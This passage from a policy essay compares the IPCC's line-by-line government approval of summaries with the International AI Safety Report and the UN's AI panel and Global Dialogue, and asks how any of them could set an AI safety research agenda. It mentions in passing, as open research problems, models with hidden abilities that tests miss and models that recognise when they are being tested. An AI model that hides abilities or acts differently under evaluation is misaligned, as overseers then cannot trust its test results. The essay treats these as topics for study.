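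In the IPCC, a government cannot normally change a sentence without the authors' consent, because the panel would face severe criticism for overruling its scientists. But governments can agree among themselves to delete the sentence. A government can also have its disagreement recorded in a footnote or in the minutes, and most prefer the minutes because fewer people will see who objected. As a last resort, the authors can quit. In 2014 governments nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice, but its authors threatened to resign, and the two sides reached a compromise the next day.

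Governments also influence each report before the scientists start writing, because they approve its outline. De Pryck notes that oil-producing countries have sometimes opposed the term "fossil fuel" at that stage.

### What approval cuts and what it adds

Summit statements tend to get vaguer over months of negotiation, whereas the IPCC's climate summaries get longer. In *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries*, Mach, Freeman and colleagues (2016) compared the drafts that governments received with the final versions of eight summaries from 2007 to 2014. All eight had grown, by 17% to 53%.

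They classified all 886 revisions to one of these summaries, the 2014 one on the impacts of climate change. Its authors made 598 of them before the session in response to governments' written comments, mostly to improve clarity, explanation and scientific rigour. The other 288 came during the session, where delegates cared more about relevance to policy and having enough examples. One of the researchers, Christopher Field, had helped to lead the IPCC, so a favourable verdict is not surprising, but they also counted what was lost.

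The 2014 summary on *mitigation*, meaning ways to reduce emissions, lost the most. Its section on international cooperation shrank from 677 words to 233. The summary also lost three figures that showed emissions by countries' region or income group.

Pidcock (2014), in *IPCC authors discuss how science meets politics*, explains that the deleted material was politically awkward for both sides in the climate negotiations. It showed that rich countries had caused most past emissions and that emerging economies accounted for most of the recent growth. The delegates could not agree on it and time was short, so they took it out. Robert Stavins, one of the report's senior authors, complained that governments had rejected any text that conflicted with their negotiating positions. David Victor, another critic, said that a few countries could block findings on which a large number of scientists agreed.

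Ottmar Edenhofer, who chaired the group that wrote the report, replied that the summary was scientifically credible and consistent with the full report, which still included the missing material. Both sides can be right, since nobody showed that the approved summary contained a false sentence, but it did leave out important information. A year before governments met in Paris to divide up the work of cutting emissions, a minister who read only the summary would not have learned how emissions had shifted between rich and emerging economies.

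Governments do not always win such disputes. In 2013 China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed a finding that warming depends almost linearly on the total carbon dioxide ever emitted, which implies a limited "carbon budget". According to *Changing climate change*, the finding was reportedly the last part of that year's summary to be approved. The scientists who drafted it had heard rumours of resistance and had prepared evidence for each sentence. The passage survived and grew from 145 words to 275, according to Mach and colleagues' figures.

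More recent sessions have had similar disputes. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* describes how the United States, China and Saudi Arabia weakened the message of the 2023 summary. The article relies on a newsletter that was the only news outlet allowed into the room.

### Does approval make governments accept the findings?

The usual defence of line-by-line approval is that it gives governments "ownership" of the science. A government that has approved a sentence should find it hard to dispute that sentence in climate negotiations. Pidcock quotes Navroz Dubash and two others who helped write the mitigation report as calling approval "precisely what makes the IPCC distinct from any number of technical reports".

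The evidence for this is mixed. De Pryck considers approval one of the main reasons for the IPCC's high standing with policymakers, and campaigners have used the approved summaries as evidence in court. But in 2018 the United States approved the summary of a report on 1.5°C of warming, then asked for the minutes to state that its approval was not an endorsement of all the report's findings. Later that year, at the UN climate conference, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia opposed even "welcoming" the report.

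Approval by a government's delegates may also do little to inform other politicians in the same country. *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency* reports that British parliamentarians underestimate how urgently global emissions need to peak, one of the IPCC's main messages. This is not a direct test of ownership, because parliamentarians do not attend approval sessions, but they would have to vote for the policies.

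### The International AI Safety Report

The governments that commissioned the International AI Safety Report at Bletchley gave themselves much less control. They nominate members of an advisory panel that comments on drafts, but Yoshua Bengio and the other writers make the final decisions about what the report says.

Thirty countries, including the United States and China, nominated advisers for the 2025 edition, as did the EU, the OECD and the UN. The 2026 edition had the backing of more than 30 countries and international organisations, including Britain, China and the EU. The United States declined to back it, as Bengio confirmed to Time. The refusal did not change the report's text, whereas an American objection at the IPCC could have delayed the summary for days or removed some paragraphs from it.

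### The UN's panel and its Global Dialogue

The UN has separated the science from the politics more formally. In August 2025 the General Assembly created two bodies, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Its resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), limits both to civilian uses of AI.

The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had to publish an open call and propose a list, with no more than two people of the same nationality or from the same organisation. He chose from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

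The General Assembly had created the panel without a vote, but in February 2026 the United States insisted on a vote on its members. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* records 117 countries in favour and two against, the United States and Paraguay. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and about 70 of the UN's 193 members did not take part. The American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian nominee, who it said helped run a state-owned bank.

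The panel must publish one report a year that summarises existing research and is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". It can therefore report that current tests miss some dangerous abilities but cannot tell governments to make testing compulsory. The resolution does not specify whether "more research is needed on hidden abilities" would count as a prescription. Scientific assessments often contain sentences like that, so the panel could probably list open problems, although nobody has asked it for a research agenda.

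Governments do not approve the UN AI panel's report. Their only formal channel to the panel is through its co-chairs, who meet the General Assembly up to twice a year to hear its views. Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, recalls in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that developing countries wanted a weak link through which governments could give guidance, while richer countries opposed any channel for influence. Governments agreed more easily that technology companies should not influence the panel, yet four of its 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies.

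The resolution also left open how the members should settle disagreements among themselves. Britain's delegate urged them to agree on and publish rules for writing reports and handling differences of opinion. Until they do, outsiders cannot tell whether one dissenting member can hold up a sentence or a majority can overrule that member.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI finished its *Preliminary Report* in three months, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026), whereas an IPCC cycle takes six or seven years. The report, published on 1 July 2026, covers seven areas, from the economy to child safety. Its main warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with what AI systems can do. Bengio released a joint message about the report with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa.

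Five days later, the panel's report was the starting point for the first Global Dialogue, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*, 163 countries sent delegations, including more than 60 ministers. The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, who co-chaired the meeting, wrote an 18-page summary, published on 8 September. The delegations did not negotiate a declaration, and no government had to accept the summary because it is a chair's statement.

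The co-chairs saw "emerging convergence" in four areas, which UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

- AI could do a great deal for development, if countries weigh its risks and build their own capacity.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills decide which countries benefit.
- Human rights matter at every stage of AI's development and use, and children need particular protection.
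- Nobody can govern AI alone, and the UN is a good place to meet.

None of the four is about safety research. Even the third is less settled than it looks. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) compares delegations' statements in Geneva and finds that the EU, Australia and Uruguay referred to human rights law, while the joint statement of the Group of 77 and China did not mention human rights. Only the United States rejected the whole exercise, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. Michael Kratsios, who had led the American delegation in New Delhi, spoke against "centralized control and global governance" of AI.

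The task will be harder at the next Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs, from South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, must consult governments and get them "to agree on common understandings on priority areas" for governing AI. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) explains that the result will feed into a UN review in September 2027. At that review, the General Assembly may also decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue.

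### Could one of these produce a research agenda?

Line-by-line approval would probably do less damage to a research agenda than it did to the mitigation summary. In 2014 governments deleted material that sorted countries into groups and suggested who should do more. Most research problems in AI safety, such as how to detect a model's hidden abilities, don't involve comparing countries or assigning blame. Delegates might just ask the scientists to explain them better, as they often do at the IPCC.

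Governments would be more likely to object to some topics than to others. A government might see research on computer chips that report what is running on them as a step towards foreign inspection of its data centres. Research on the risks of open-weight models could look like criticism of the countries whose companies release them. If the record on climate is a guide, governments would cut these topics first. They are also among the topics where cooperation between governments would help most.

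The bigger difficulties with the IPCC model are time and American participation. Approval takes only a week, but the drafting and reviews before it take years, and a list of open problems in AI can be out of date within months. A body that approved only a few pages a year could be faster. It would still need the consent of every participating government, so it would have to either persuade the United States, which "totally" rejects global governance of AI, or meet without it.

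The International AI Safety Report could include a detailed list of research priorities almost immediately, since its writers control the text and already point out gaps in the evidence. But a government that backs the report has not agreed to specific sentences in it, let alone to pay for anything. The countries behind the report asked for an assessment of the evidence, so they would also have to want a list of priorities.

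The UN, by contrast, could get more than a hundred governments to support a text, but the "priority areas" they agree on in 2027 are likely to be broad, such as protecting children or sharing computing power. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) argues that even where companies and researchers take part in international AI forums, states still decide the agenda and the outcomes. Even if the panel describes a research problem precisely, governments will choose whether to take it up.

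### Citing an expert agenda

Governments could avoid most of these difficulties by negotiating one short statement that refers to a document scientists have already written. The leaders in Seoul did this when they negotiated one clause about using the International AI Safety Report without negotiating its findings.

A summit could refer to the Singapore Consensus in the same way, with a firmer promise:

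> Each of us will fund at least one project on a problem listed in the risk assessment chapter of the 2026 Singapore Consensus, and will publish by June 2028 which problem we chose.

Officials could still argue about the word "will" and the date, but they could not make the research problems vaguer, because those are in the scientists' document. They also would not have to rank the problems, which the scientists did not manage to do. Naming the edition matters because the organisers keep revising the text, and few governments would promise to support a version they have not seen. Naming a single chapter would keep them from seeming to endorse the political passages in the conclusion.

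Governments may still refuse to cite a text they had no part in. A government in Africa or Latin America could fairly ask why its research money should follow a list drawn up by researchers from so few countries. Such governments might more easily accept a document from the UN panel, since its members come from every region and the General Assembly appointed them. The panel can publish short thematic briefs between its annual reports, and one could set out the open problems in testing.

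Governments can also disagree over how to cite a report. The four countries that resisted "welcoming" the 1.5°C report belonged to the body that had approved its summary line by line. In Seoul, by contrast, governments cited a report whose text they had never approved. Approval therefore seems neither necessary nor sufficient for a citation, which seems to depend mainly on whether governments want to use the document.

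A small group could start without waiting for the UN. The Network came close with its research agenda on synthetic content, though that covered one narrow subject and government institutes wrote it. Its ten members could do something similar with a problem from the Singapore list, such as models that recognise when they are being tested, which several of their institutes already face.
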